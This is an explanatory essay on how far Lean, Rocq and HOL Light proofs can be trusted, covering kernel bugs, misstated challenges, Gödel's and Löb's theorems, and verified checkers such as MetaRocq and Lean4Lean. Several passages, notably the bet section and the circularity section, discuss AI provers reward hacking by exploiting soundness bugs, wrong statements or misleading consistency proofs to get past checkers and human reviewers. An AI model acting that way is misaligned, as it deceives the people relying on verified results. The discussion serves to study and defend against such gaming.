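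*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported bug #14576, looked for bugs in this library. He removed the theorems and documentation to keep Claude, the AI model he used, from learning that the code was verified and giving up early. Claude ran the library about 106 million times on randomly altered inputs over roughly 19 hours.

It found no memory errors in the library's own code, which is impressive because ordinary compression libraries have had such errors for decades. It did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime allocated only about 23 bytes, so the program could write far past the end of the block. The second was in the code that opens archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code didn't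 check the file size declared in the archive, so a 156-byte file could make the program request several exabytes of memory and crash.

The theorem above would not have ruled out the second fault even if it had covered the archive code. It applies only to files that the library itself compressed, and an attacker can write an archive by hand. On its own, it would also hold for a compressor that left every file unchanged. Neither gap is a mistake in a proof, so Comparator would not have flagged either one.

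### What the theorem says

Pollack left it to a person to decide whether a formal statement means what its author claims. That person usually reads the statement on a screen, so the program that displays it has to be correct too.

Suppose a proof assistant lets users give a new constant any name they like. Someone defines a proposition called "1 = 0" and makes it equal to True. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of this proposition, and the screen shows

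$$\vdash 1 = 0.$$

In *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), Wiedijk named this kind of failure after Pollack. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. The example fails this test because the system would read the printed text as the ordinary equation 1 = 0. Wiedijk acted as a malicious user and tried such tricks on several systems. Ken Kubota, who wrote the proof checker R0, told the Isabelle mailing list that it was amusing to see HOL Light's printer and parser "put on the rack".

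A proof assistant can display formulas misleadingly even if it reads them back correctly. If the printer swapped "true" and "false" and the parser swapped them back, every formula would parse back to the original, but readers would be misled. Mark Adams, the author of HOL Zero, therefore required printed formulas to represent the underlying formulas faithfully as well as parse back correctly. Kubota recommended both properties but thought that only less interactive systems, such as HOL Zero or R0, could probably be made immune to a malicious user.

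Comparator avoids most of this problem because it compares exported expressions and never relies on the solution's printed form. The challenge's author still has to write the right statement, however, and a statement can be wrong without any tricks of display. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberate example from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The false version amounts to this:

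$$\text{for every even } n \ge 6 \text{ there are primes } p, q \text{ with } (p+q) - n = 0.$$

Over the integers, this would be the conjecture for numbers from 6 up. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every $n$, and the proof is trivial. All six kernels in an online version of Comparator correctly accepted it. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

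This shows that such a mistake can pass every check, though a deliberate example cannot show how often people make one by accident. Rute expected a large number of challenges to contain mistakes. He also pointed out that many proofs arrive without a challenge, so someone has to extract one from the solution afterwards. Böving warned against doing this automatically with AI-written code, because Comparator depends completely on the challenge being trustworthy. Rute's better suggestion was to rewrite the statement from scratch, without looking at the solution, and use the original proof to prove the new version.

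Some challenges also ask the solver to supply a definition, which opens another loophole. Suppose the task is to settle whether a conjecture is true:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem settled : Conjecture ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The challenge's author wants `Answer` to be True or False, but a solver can define it as `Conjecture` itself, which reduces the theorem to the trivial claim that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Reservoir's *Comparator*, which documents an earlier version, therefore requires another reviewer, possibly a human, for every solution of this kind.

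Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully reliable at checking that a formal statement matches the informal one, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Their result covers every possible text, including very strange ones, so a mathematician can still confirm that ten lines of Lean state Goldbach's conjecture. But it is a good reason not to expect a program that certifies translations in general.

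### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026 two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, made a public bet of $256 on whether a flawed proof would get past both Comparator and the people reading it. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof (for example, of a significant open problem) that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the community's forum, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to come to light. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

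Max expects this because AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on tasks that a program can grade, and Lean proofs are perhaps the best such task. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. He wonders whether OpenAI's models, while trying to cheat in training, found some of the soundness bugs that the company reported. His background in security has also taught him not to assume he can foresee every attack. Some past attacks exploited the physics of memory chips, which no one would have noticed by reading the code.

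Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, agrees that there will be more soundness bugs and that models will exploit them, but he thinks experts will probably catch the exploits. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean's own metaprogramming lets people examine a suspicious proof from many angles. To tamper with Lean, a file has to call certain distinctive functions, and a simple text search will often find them. If the attack is on the kernel, experts can load the exported text into a fresh copy of Lean and study it without running any of the attacker's code. He worries more about very long proofs, because people can audit a short proof well, but a model can hide a small exploit among 100 million lines.

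His argument is strongest for attacks on Lean itself. He concedes that he has said little about wrong statements. These are probably Max's best chance, because a search for suspicious code will not reveal a definition that is slightly too weak. But a proof of a famous conjecture is the most likely to attract two experts, and many famous conjectures have short statements. Google DeepMind has kept a public catalogue of formal versions of conjectures since 2025, so a proof of something slightly different would stand out. A subtle error is more likely to survive in a theorem that needs dozens of new definitions.

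The bet runs until September 2027. Kumar's disproof would not have won it for Max even if it had come later, because both human reviewers and Claude could see the cheat. Karazoupis's theorem does not count either, since he announced the flaw himself. The bet also excludes proofs that no expert reads, which include most of those that AI systems now write.

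## What a proof assistant can and cannot prove about itself

Experts can catch some bad proofs and extra checkers can catch others, but neither proves that a kernel is correct. A kernel is a fairly short program, and proving things about programs is one of the main uses of a proof assistant. Several people have therefore tried to verify a kernel, often with the proof assistant it belongs to. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what these attempts can achieve.

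### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. The logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL Light all qualify. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "$T$ proves $A$" becomes a statement of arithmetic. We write $\Box A$ for that statement and $\bot$ for a contradiction, so $\neg\Box\bot$ means that $T$ is consistent.

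Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that if $T$ is consistent, $T$ does not prove $\neg\Box\bot$. Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box A \to A, \text{ then } T \vdash A.$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $A$, then $A$" only when $T$ can prove $A$ anyway.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's in a few lines. Suppose $T$ proves $\neg\Box\bot$. Denying a statement means claiming that it implies a contradiction, so $T$ proves $\Box\bot \to \bot$. By Löb's theorem, with $\bot$ in place of $A$, $T$ proves $\bot$ and is therefore inconsistent.

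The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lead up to the proof of Löb's theorem with a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. It uses a sentence $S$ that refers to itself: "If $S$ is true, Santa is real." Suppose $S$ is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa is real. This shows that if $S$ is true, Santa is real, which is what $S$ states. So $S$ is true, and therefore Santa is real.

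The joke fails in a formal system because, by a theorem of Tarski, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own statements. But $T$ can define provability. Löb's proof needs three facts about it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

- If $T \vdash A$, then $T \vdash \Box A$.
- $T \vdash \Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
- $T \vdash \Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

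Now assume that $T \vdash \Box A \to A$. Using Gödel's methods, we can construct a sentence $S$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box S \to A$.

1. $T$ proves $S \to (\Box S \to A)$. By the first two facts, it also proves $\Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box A)$.
2. $T$ proves $\Box S \to \Box\Box S$ by the third fact, so it proves $\Box S \to \Box A$.
3. With the assumption $\Box A \to A$, this gives $\Box S \to A$.
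4. That is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ proves $S$ and therefore $\Box S$.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give $A$.

If a system could prove its own consistency, $\neg\Box\bot$, the proof would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The more serious consequence of being unable to prove $\neg\Box\bot$ in $T$ is that weaker systems cannot prove $T$'s consistency either, since they prove nothing that $T$ cannot. Proving Lean's logic consistent therefore requires assuming something that Lean's logic does not provide.

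A system can also appear to break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a modified notion of provability, due to Rosser, that counts a proof of $A$ only if no proof of "not $A$" has a smaller code number. In a consistent system, this notion and ordinary provability give exactly the same theorems. But $T$ can prove that $\bot$ is not provable in Rosser's sense, because it has some proof of $\neg\bot$ and only needs to check that none of the finitely many smaller codes is a proof of $\bot$. An AI system could therefore submit a correct Lean proof of a statement that looks like "Lean is consistent", and only someone who read the definitions carefully would see that the proof gives little assurance of Lean's consistency.

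### Reflection principles

A reflection principle for $T$ is the list of all statements of the form

$$\Box A \to A,$$

one for each $A$. Anyone who trusts $T$ already believes them all. By Löb's theorem, though, $T$ proves only the trivial ones. Lean cannot prove "if Lean proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" unless it can prove the conjecture itself.

It is possible to add every statement on the list to $T$ as an axiom. This gives a stronger system $T'$, which proves that $T$ is consistent (take $\bot$ for $A$). But the box in those axioms refers to proofs in $T$, and $T'$ has more proofs than $T$. A reflection principle for $T'$ would be a new list, which would lead to a still stronger $T''$, and so on without end. Suppose someone instead writes the axioms so that the box refers to the enlarged system itself. That system proves $\Box A \to A$ for every $A$, so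 by Löb's theorem it proves every $A$, including $\bot$. No consistent system can therefore have its own full reflection principle. (Researchers who study self-modifying AI agents call the corresponding problem for them the Löbian obstacle.)

This matters for proof assistants because reflection would let a user verify a fast new checker once, run it on a huge proof, and take the conclusion as a theorem without sending the proof to the kernel. The verification would show that whatever the new checker accepts is provable. To get from "provable" to the theorem itself, the user needs either reflection or an ordinary proof that the kernel can check.

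### What is left to prove

Gödel's theorem leaves three useful kinds of result within reach:

- The kernel's code follows the rules of its logic. This is an ordinary claim about a program, and nothing in Gödel's or Löb's theorem stands in its way.
- The logic is consistent, given some stronger assumption.
- A weakened version of the logic is consistent, with no extra assumption.

Wiedijk's research proposal *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* explains why the result about code is worth having on its own. It implies that if the logic is consistent, the program will never accept a proof of `False`. The assumption of consistency takes a few lines to state, while the program is hundreds of lines long and full of detail. People are much more likely to make a mistake in the program than to be wrong about a well-studied logic.

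MetaRocq, a verified checker for Rocq written in Rocq, takes a similar approach and assumes that computation in Rocq's logic always terminates.

### Harrison's verification of HOL Light

In 2006 John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, verified a model of its kernel in HOL Light itself. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, he admits that a system with a stronger logic, such as Mizar, would have been the obvious choice. He used HOL Light because he knew it best. He obtained two consistency results:

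$$\text{HOL} + I \vdash \mathrm{Con}(\text{HOL}) \qquad\qquad \text{HOL} \vdash \mathrm{Con}(\text{HOL} - \infty)$$

Here HOL − ∞ is HOL without its axiom of infinity, and $I$ is a new axiom about large sets. In both cases the proving system is stronger than the one it proves consistent, as Gödel's theorem requires.

The two proofs are almost identical. Harrison first defined HOL's types and terms as data inside HOL, and rewrote the kernel's OCaml functions as HOL functions on that data. He used these to define which statements HOL's rules can prove. He then built a universe of sets and interpreted every type as a set and every term as a member of its type's set. Finally, he showed that under this interpretation each rule derives only true statements from true statements, so the rules cannot prove a false one.

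The hard part is finding a universe large enough to hold every type. HOL starts with two types, `bool` for truth values and `ind` for individuals, and forms a new type of functions from any two types. The axiom of infinity makes `ind` infinite. Without that axiom, `ind` can have just one member. `bool` has two members, so there are $2^2 = 4$ functions from `bool` to `bool` and $2^4 = 16$ functions from those to `bool`. Every type is then finite, and all the types fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL can provide because it includes the axiom.

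With the axiom of infinity, `ind` has to be at least as large as the set of natural numbers. The functions from `ind` to `bool` then form a larger infinite set, the functions from those to `bool` a larger one again, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough for all of these. Harrison's axiom $I$ provides a size $\iota$ that is:

$$\aleph_0 < \iota \quad\text{and}\quad 2^\kappa < \iota \text{ whenever } \kappa < \iota,$$

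where $\aleph_0$ is the size of the natural numbers. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists, so the axiom asks for nothing exotic.

The result for HOL − ∞ covers the mistakes that Harrison was worried about, even though it leaves out the infinite sets that almost all mathematics needs. Nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

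One of his examples shows how delicate renaming is. HOL tells variables apart by type as well as by name, so `x : bool` and `x : α` are different variables. The function

```
λ(x : bool). (x : α)
```

ignores its input and always returns the other `x`. It therefore gives the same result for true and false, and HOL can prove this. HOL also lets users replace the type variable α with any type in a proved theorem. If the kernel simply put `bool` for α, the function would become `λ(x : bool). (x : bool)`, which returns its input. The theorem would then state that true equals false. The kernel has to rename one of the variables first, and its code for this is the most intricate that Harrison verified. He found no error in it, and wrote that he was "genuinely pleased" to have convinced himself that it was right.

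### What Harrison's model left out

Harrison called his model imperfect but quite detailed. It differs from the running program in several ways:

- It has no definitions. HOL Light users can add new constants and types, but the model has a fixed list of each.
- It omits a shortcut that the kernel uses to save memory, which is to return the original term if none of its parts have changed.
- OCaml code can abandon a calculation by raising an exception. HOL functions cannot, so Harrison encoded exceptions by hand as a special kind of result.
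- It does not properly represent the possibility that an OCaml function runs forever.
- It contains nothing about OCaml itself. Harrison knew of one problem there: at the time, a program could alter OCaml text strings after creating them, which weakened the protection around the kernel's terms and theorems.

Harrison also translated the code by hand. Wiedijk thought anyone could see the translation was right by comparing the two files, but he still counted the hand translation as a gap. He also pointed out that the simplified kernel could not check existing HOL proofs, although it kept more than half of the original code.

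The most worrying omission is definitions, because HOL had already had a soundness bug in its rules for them. Early versions accepted definitions in which a type variable appeared on the right-hand side but not in the type of the new constant. Someone could define a truth value $c$ as "α has only one member". Replacing α with a type that has one member makes $c$ true, and replacing it with `bool` makes $c$ false. The bug in Isabelle's check for circular definitions was in the same part of the logic. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later extended Harrison's proof to cover definitions and produced a verified implementation. This line of work led to Candle and its soundness theorem for machine code.

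### Models of Lean and Rocq in set theory

The logics of Lean and Rocq are much stronger than HOL, so proving them consistent takes a stronger assumption than Harrison's axiom $I$. The usual choice is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with inaccessible cardinals, which are sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the operations of set theory. The sets built up before reaching an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so the existence of one implies that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC therefore cannot prove that any exist unless ZFC is inconsistent. Most set theorists regard them as a mild addition to ZFC.

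Mario Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis interprets Lean's types as sets. In this model, `False` is the empty set and a true proposition is a set whose single member represents all of its proofs. Carneiro showed that every term belongs to the set for its type, so no term can have type `False`. Each of Lean's universes has to be closed under forming function types and new inductive types, and an inaccessible cardinal provides a collection of sets with that property.

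Benjamin Werner had gone in the other direction in 1997, by building set theory inside type theory. In Lean, his definition of a set would look like this:

```
inductive SET : Type 1 where
  | sup : (A : Type) → (A → SET) → SET
```

A set consists of a type A of labels and a function that assigns a set to each label. If A has no members, the result is the empty set. Two of these objects count as equal if every member of each equals some member of the other. With the axiom of choice, Werner could prove all the axioms of ZFC for them, and each higher universe provides room for another inaccessible cardinal. (*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, a paper from September 2026, treats a case without choice: *CIC + EM $\vdash$ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that type theory with excluded middle proves the consistency of ZF.)

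Together, the two constructions show that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with the axioms "there are at least $n$ inaccessible cardinals" for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. *Proof-irrelevant model of CC with predicative induction and judgmental equality* (2011) and *Consistency of the Predicative Calculus of Cumulative Inductive Constructions (pCuIC)* (2017) give set-theoretic models of logics close to Rocq's, and both use an infinite sequence of inaccessible cardinals.

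Carneiro's proof was about Lean 3. According to *Lean4Lean*, it no longer applies directly to Lean 4, mainly because of nested inductive types and a new rule that makes any record equal to the record rebuilt from its fields. Sebastian Ullrich's dissertation covers some of the changes. Carneiro's proof was also done on paper, and *Lean4Lean* listed formalising it as future work.

### Does Lean prove the same arithmetic as set theory?

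Two systems can each be consistent if and only if the other is, and still prove different statements about arithmetic. For example, ZFC is consistent if and only if ZFC with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent. But the second system proves that a contradiction in ZFC exists, which is false if ZFC is consistent. So a mathematician who trusts set theory could accept that Lean is consistent and still doubt some of its theorems.

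This doubt doesn't affect statements such as Goldbach's conjecture, where a single calculation settles each case, because a consistent system cannot prove such a statement if it is false. It does affect the twin prime conjecture, which *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) uses as its example. In the paper's version, for every $a$ there is a $b$ such that neither $a+b$ nor $a+b+2$ is a product of two numbers greater than 1. No finite calculation could show that some $a$ has no such $b$, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that the conjecture is true if the system proves it.

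In December 2025, Rute (2025) asked the Lean community, *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* He had believed and publicly said that they do, but was having second thoughts. Bresolin and Mamino proved that Lean and ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. This result covers a great deal of mathematics, since such sets can encode real numbers and continuous functions, but it doesn't cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

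Their proof runs through the two models:

1. If set theory proves a statement, then Lean proves that the statement holds in Werner's model. The model's natural numbers match Lean's own type `Nat`, so Lean proves the statement in its usual form.
2. If Lean proves a statement, then set theory proves that it holds in Carneiro's model. The natural numbers there match the usual ones of set theory, so set theory proves the statement too.

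Bresolin and Mamino formalised the step from Werner's model to `Nat` in Lean. Formalising the other direction in a set-theoretic proof assistant would be a large job, but it could produce a program that translates Lean proofs into set theory, where they could be checked. They are not sure this would be practical.

They describe the set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which has to mean a separate axiom for each $n$ that there are at least $n$ of them. A single axiom that there are infinitely many would be enough to prove Lean consistent. Since consistency is a statement of arithmetic, their result would then require Lean to prove it too, which Gödel's theorem rules out if Lean is consistent.

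Their theorem also gives Lean a counterpart to Harrison's result for HOL − ∞. For any fixed number of universes, set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals proves that Lean restricted to those universes is consistent, and so Lean proves it too. Any given Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it belongs to a part of Lean that Lean can prove consistent. But Lean cannot prove the single statement that, for every number of universes, Lean restricted to that number is consistent.

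### The charge of circularity

If HOL Light's kernel had a soundness bug, it could accept a false proof that it has none. Harrison raised this objection himself. One of his two replies was that a bug nobody had noticed in other work was unlikely to turn up by chance in the consistency proof. Wiedijk agreed, added that a person would be paying attention while writing the proof, and considered the remaining risk to be "only of philosophical importance".

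The strength of this reply depends on who writes the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the code has a soundness bug. If it has none, an honest author eventually completes the proof. If it has one, the claim is false, and the author can complete the proof only by accidentally exploiting a bug, which has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, the chance that the code has a bug falls from 50% to about 0.1%. A proof by an honest author is therefore good evidence even though the reasoning is circular.

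Suppose the proof's author is an AI system that is rewarded for any accepted proof and is good at finding bugs. If the kernel has a bug, the system will probably find and exploit it. The kernel would then accept a proof whether or not it has a bug, so the chance of a bug stays close to 50%. Harrison and Wiedijk wrote long before this was a realistic concern, and their argument from accident doesn't hold in this case.

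Harrison's other reply, that a different system can recheck the proof, is stronger. HOL Light can record its proofs in a form that Isabelle/HOL can check, using a translation by Steven Obua. Isabelle has a similar logic but a very different internal design, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. Wiedijk also planned to recheck the proof in HOL4 and ProofPower. A cheating author would then need a proof that all these systems wrongly accept, which is harder but still possible, as the Collatz disproof showed. Rechecking removes most of the circularity in trusting the program, but it doesn't help someone who doubts the logic itself, because all these systems use much the same logic.

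Carneiro was similarly relaxed in 2018, when Patrick Massot asked on the Lean community's forum whether formalising the theory of Lean in Lean would be self-referential. Carneiro agreed that it would, but noted that other proof assistants had already proved parts of themselves. The property he was working on at the time, that every term has essentially one type, was also weaker than soundness, so Gödel's theorem did not rule out proving it.

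An unfinished verification can still be useful, because a bug can show up as a step that can't be proved. While verifying lean4lean, Carneiro had to prove that a shortcut for simplifying functions was safe. The shortcut depends on whether an expression contains certain variables. Lean stores the answer with the expression, in a 20-bit field, to avoid searching the expression each time. Carneiro could not prove that the stored answer was always right, because a sufficiently deep expression overflowed the field. Lean reported an error but then continued with the value 0, which means that the expression contains none of these variables.

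Working backwards from the failed proof, Carneiro found a way to exploit a version of the same fault in universe levels. Taking the maximum of 0 and a level $u$ gives $u$ again, however many times it is repeated. After about 17 million repetitions, Lean no longer detected that the expression contained $u$, so it treated the expression as equal to the one for a different level $v$. This made two different universes equal, which is unsound. Carneiro found the bug without running any tests, and an ordinary test was unlikely to include an expression 17 million levels deep. Lean's developers fixed the bug after he reported it.

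## Type checkers verified inside type theory: MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Lean4Lean is one of several projects that aim to verify a type checker for a proof assistant inside that same proof assistant. MetaRocq, which does this for Rocq, is older, and its proof is more complete but covers a smaller part of its language. Both projects follow the same basic plan, which a toy language can illustrate.

### A toy checker and its proof

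Suppose a language has one basic type, function types, variables, functions and function application. A programmer can represent its types and terms as data in Lean:

```
inductive Ty where
  | base  : Ty
  | arrow : Ty → Ty → Ty
  deriving DecidableEq

inductive Term where
  | var : Nat → Term
  | lam : Ty → Term → Term
  | app : Term → Term → Term
```

Here `lam A b` is a function with body `b` and an input of type `A`, and `var 0` refers to the input of the innermost function. The function that returns its input unchanged is `lam base (var 0)`.

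The typing rules come next. They form a relation between a list Γ of the variables' types, a term and a type:

```
inductive HasType : List Ty → Term → Ty → Prop where
  | var : Γ[i]? = some A → HasType Γ (.var i) A
  | lam : HasType (A :: Γ) b B → HasType Γ (.lam A b) (.arrow A B)
  | app : HasType Γ f (.arrow A B) → HasType Γ a A →
          HasType Γ (.app f a) B
```

This relation defines which terms have which types, but it is not a program for finding the type. The checker is a separate function:

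```
def infer (Γ : List Ty) : Term → Option Ty
  | .var i   => Γ[i]?
  | .lam A b => do
      let B ← infer (A :: Γ) b
      return .arrow A B
  | .app f a => do
      let .arrow A B ← infer Γ f | none
      let A' ← infer Γ a
      if A = A' then return B else none
```

Two theorems connect the function to the relation:

- Soundness: if `infer Γ t` returns A, then `HasType Γ t A` holds.
- Completeness: if `HasType Γ t A` holds, then `infer Γ t` returns A.

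The soundness proof is by induction on terms, with one case for each of the three kinds. Suppose the checker has accepted `app f a` with type B. Then it found the type `arrow A B` for f and the type A for a. Both types are correct by induction, since f and a are smaller terms, so the third typing rule gives `app f a` the type B. If the checker didn't compare the argument's type with the type the function expects, this step would fail. A missing check in a real kernel would block its soundness proof in the same way.

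### When types can compute

In Lean and Rocq, the test `A = A'` becomes the hardest part of the checker. Types can contain programs, so the checker has to simplify both sides before comparing them. Proving that this test is correct requires several facts about the language itself, known as its metatheory.

Confluence means that if a term can simplify in two different ways, further steps can reduce both results to the same term. For example, `(fun x => x + x) (1 + 2)` can become `(1 + 2) + (1 + 2)` or `(fun x => x + x) 3`, and both simplify to 6. Without confluence, the checker could simplify two equal types to different results and wrongly reject a proof.

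Subject reduction means that simplifying a term never changes its type. A checker needs this property because it replaces terms with simpler versions without checking their types again.

Strong normalisation means that simplifying a term always stops, whatever order the steps come in. This guarantees that the checker stops. It also implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, because a fully simplified proof of `False` would have to start with one of `False`'s constructors, and `False` has none. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of Rocq's consistency inside Rocq, so Rocq cannot prove strong normalisation either.

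### MetaRocq's theorems and assumptions

Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner made an early attempt at a verified checker in *Coq in Coq* (1997). MetaRocq covers far more of the language. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and four co-authors proved a type checker for a large part of Rocq's core language sound. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2024), Sozeau, Forster and colleagues also proved the checker complete.

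Strong normalisation is an axiom in these proofs. Rocq accepts only functions that terminate, so the team needed the axiom even to define the checker as an ordinary Rocq function. Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. A reader does not have to trust the checker's code, but still has to trust the typing rules and the assumptions about them.

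According to *Lean4Lean*, MetaRocq also uses axioms to state the properties of the guard checker, which decides whether recursive definitions terminate. Both guard bugs that became known in Rocq in August 2026 were in this component, so MetaRocq's theorem would not have ruled them out.

The verified checker also leaves out three features of Rocq:

- the module system;
- template polymorphism, an older mechanism that lets one definition, such as that of lists, work in several universes;
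- η-conversion, the rule that a function `f` equals `fun x => f x`.

About half of the fixed bugs in the Rocq developers' list were in the fast evaluators or in modules, and the proof covers neither. No proof about an implementation can exclude flaws in the logic itself, such as some of the conflicts with library axioms. The proof is most relevant to the bugs in universes and ordinary typing rules, where careful programmers have repeatedly made mistakes.

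Proving completeness also exposed a fault in the official checker, which rejected some terms that the typing rules allow. Rocq's developers fixed it in version 8.14. A soundness proof alone could have left it undetected, because soundness only requires that the terms a checker accepts are well typed.

Rocq still uses its OCaml kernel. The verified checker cannot replace it because, as *Lean4Lean* explains, the checker lacks η-conversion and template polymorphism and so cannot check even Rocq's standard library. This also prevents anyone from comparing the two programs' speed on that library, the natural benchmark. Sozeau and colleagues call their checker "relatively efficient".

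### From a verified function to a running program

Evaluating the verified checker inside Rocq would rely on the kernel it is supposed to check. Running it separately requires turning it into an ordinary program. Rocq can do this through extraction, which translates Rocq definitions into languages such as OCaml, but a bug in extraction could make the resulting program behave differently from the checker that was proved correct.

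The first step of extraction is erasure, which removes types and proofs because the running program does not need them. Take a function that subtracts one from a number and requires a proof that the number is not zero. In Lean's notation:

```
before:  fun (n : Nat) (h : n ≠ 0) => n - 1
after:   fun n h => n - 1
```

A call that used to supply 5 and a proof that 5 is not zero now supplies 5 and a meaningless placeholder. This is harmless here because the function never uses h. Other programs do inspect proofs, for instance to convert data from one type to another using a proof that the types are equal. Erasure must let these programs continue without the proof, and it must also handle a placeholder that is applied as a function.

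MetaRocq includes an erasure function and a proof that if a program evaluates to a value, the erased program evaluates to the erased version of that value. A type checker's answer is essentially yes or no, with nothing to erase, so the erased checker gives the same answer as the original.

Yannick Forster, Sozeau and Nicolas Tabareau extended this work in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (2024). OCaml has no official formal definition, so they translated erased programs into Malfunction, a formally specified version of the OCaml compiler's intermediate language. They proved that programs that return simple data, such as numbers, behave correctly and can safely work with ordinary OCaml code. They also found that programs that exchange functions with such code can give wrong results or crash, even in simple combinations. The rest of the OCaml compiler and its runtime remain unverified.

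### Lean4lean: all the features first

Carneiro worked in the opposite order, first porting Lean's C++ kernel to Lean with all its features and leaving the proof for later. *Lean4Lean*, published in 2026 in the proceedings of the TYPES 2025 conference, reports that lean4lean checks Mathlib and the libraries it depends on in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the C++ kernel. Across three test libraries, lean4lean was between 20% and 50% slower than the C++ kernel, which Carneiro attributes mainly to Lean's compiler and the way it stores data.

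Because lean4lean follows the C++ kernel step by step, it is a poor independent check on that kernel, but whatever Carneiro proves about lean4lean is also strong evidence about the original.

The kernel has twelve kinds of expression, including number literals, text strings and local definitions, but Carneiro's specification has only six. A separate relation matches each kernel expression with its simpler counterpart, such as the literal 1,000,000 with a million applications of "successor" to zero. No computer has to write that expression out, because it appears only in the proof.

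Literals also show how the proof affects the program. Lean's kernel has fast built-in code for 15 operations on whole numbers, including addition. Before lean4lean uses fast addition, it checks that the definition named `Nat.add` satisfies

$$a + 0 = a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a + (n+1) = (a+n) + 1.$$

Induction then shows that the built-in answer agrees with the definition for all numbers. When Carneiro wrote the paper, the official kernel did not make this check. He calls this omission "technically unsound", although exploiting it would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean does not support.

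#### What the proof covers

The functions in Lean's kernel call one another in cycles, and Carneiro found that he could break all the cycles at four functions. One infers a term's type, one decides whether two terms are equal, and the other two simplify terms. He wrote a specification for each function and proved that all four meet their specifications, apart from the gaps described below.

Lean4Lean's specifications require two terms to be equal whenever the equality test returns true, but a false result does not imply that they are unequal. A checker that always reported an error would also satisfy these specifications. Carneiro could not aim for completeness as MetaRocq did, because Lean's checker is known to be incomplete.

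Carneiro could not assume strong normalisation either, because it is false in Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed a proof term that simplifies forever in logics like Lean's, and Carneiro gives a Lean version that makes the kernel loop when it checks an equation between ordinary numbers. This does not make Lean inconsistent, because its set-theoretic model does not depend on termination. But if Carneiro had copied MetaRocq's axiom, his theorem would have rested on a false assumption and would have established nothing. Lean4lean instead stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to the four functions, and checking all of Mathlib stays within that limit.

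The paper gives the status of the main results:

| Property | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | An extra, unused variable does no harm | Proved |
| Substitution | Replacing a variable with a term of the same type preserves typing | Proved |
| Well-formed types | If a term has type A, then A really is a type | Proved |
| Unique typing | Any two types of the same term are equal | Conjectured |
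| Inversion for function types | If two function types are equal, so are their inputs and their outputs | Conjectured |
| Strengthening | Removing an unused variable does no harm | Conjectured |
| Theory of inductive types and direct access to record fields | These features add only legitimate rules | Unfinished |
| Adding declarations to the environment | The kernel adds only what it has properly checked | Unfinished |

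The last row marks a large gap in the verification. Most of a kernel's work is checking a term against a fixed list of earlier declarations, but a theorem enters Lean only when the kernel adds it to that list. Carneiro considers this step the most significant unfinished part of the verification.

Lean4Lean's proof also relies on an assumption left over from the overflow bug that Carneiro found while working on the proof. Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the 20-bit field overflows, but proofs can still use Lean's definition of the field's value, which implies that the value is always below $2^{20}$. The assumption is that the value is always correct, which contradicts the definition for very deep expressions. It is logically false, even though no running program can reach a counterexample. Carneiro discloses this and is unlikely to have exploited it by accident,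 but a hostile author could use it to prove anything.

#### The missing theorem about unique types

The kernel relies on unique typing whenever it applies a function. Suppose a term applies the function `fun (x : A) => b` to an argument `a`. The typing rules may have accepted this term by giving the function the type `C → D` and the argument the type `C`. To simplify the term, the kernel substitutes `a` for `x` in `b`, which is legitimate only if `a` has type `A`.

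1. The function has type A → B, for some B, as well as type C → D.
2. By unique typing, these two types are equal.
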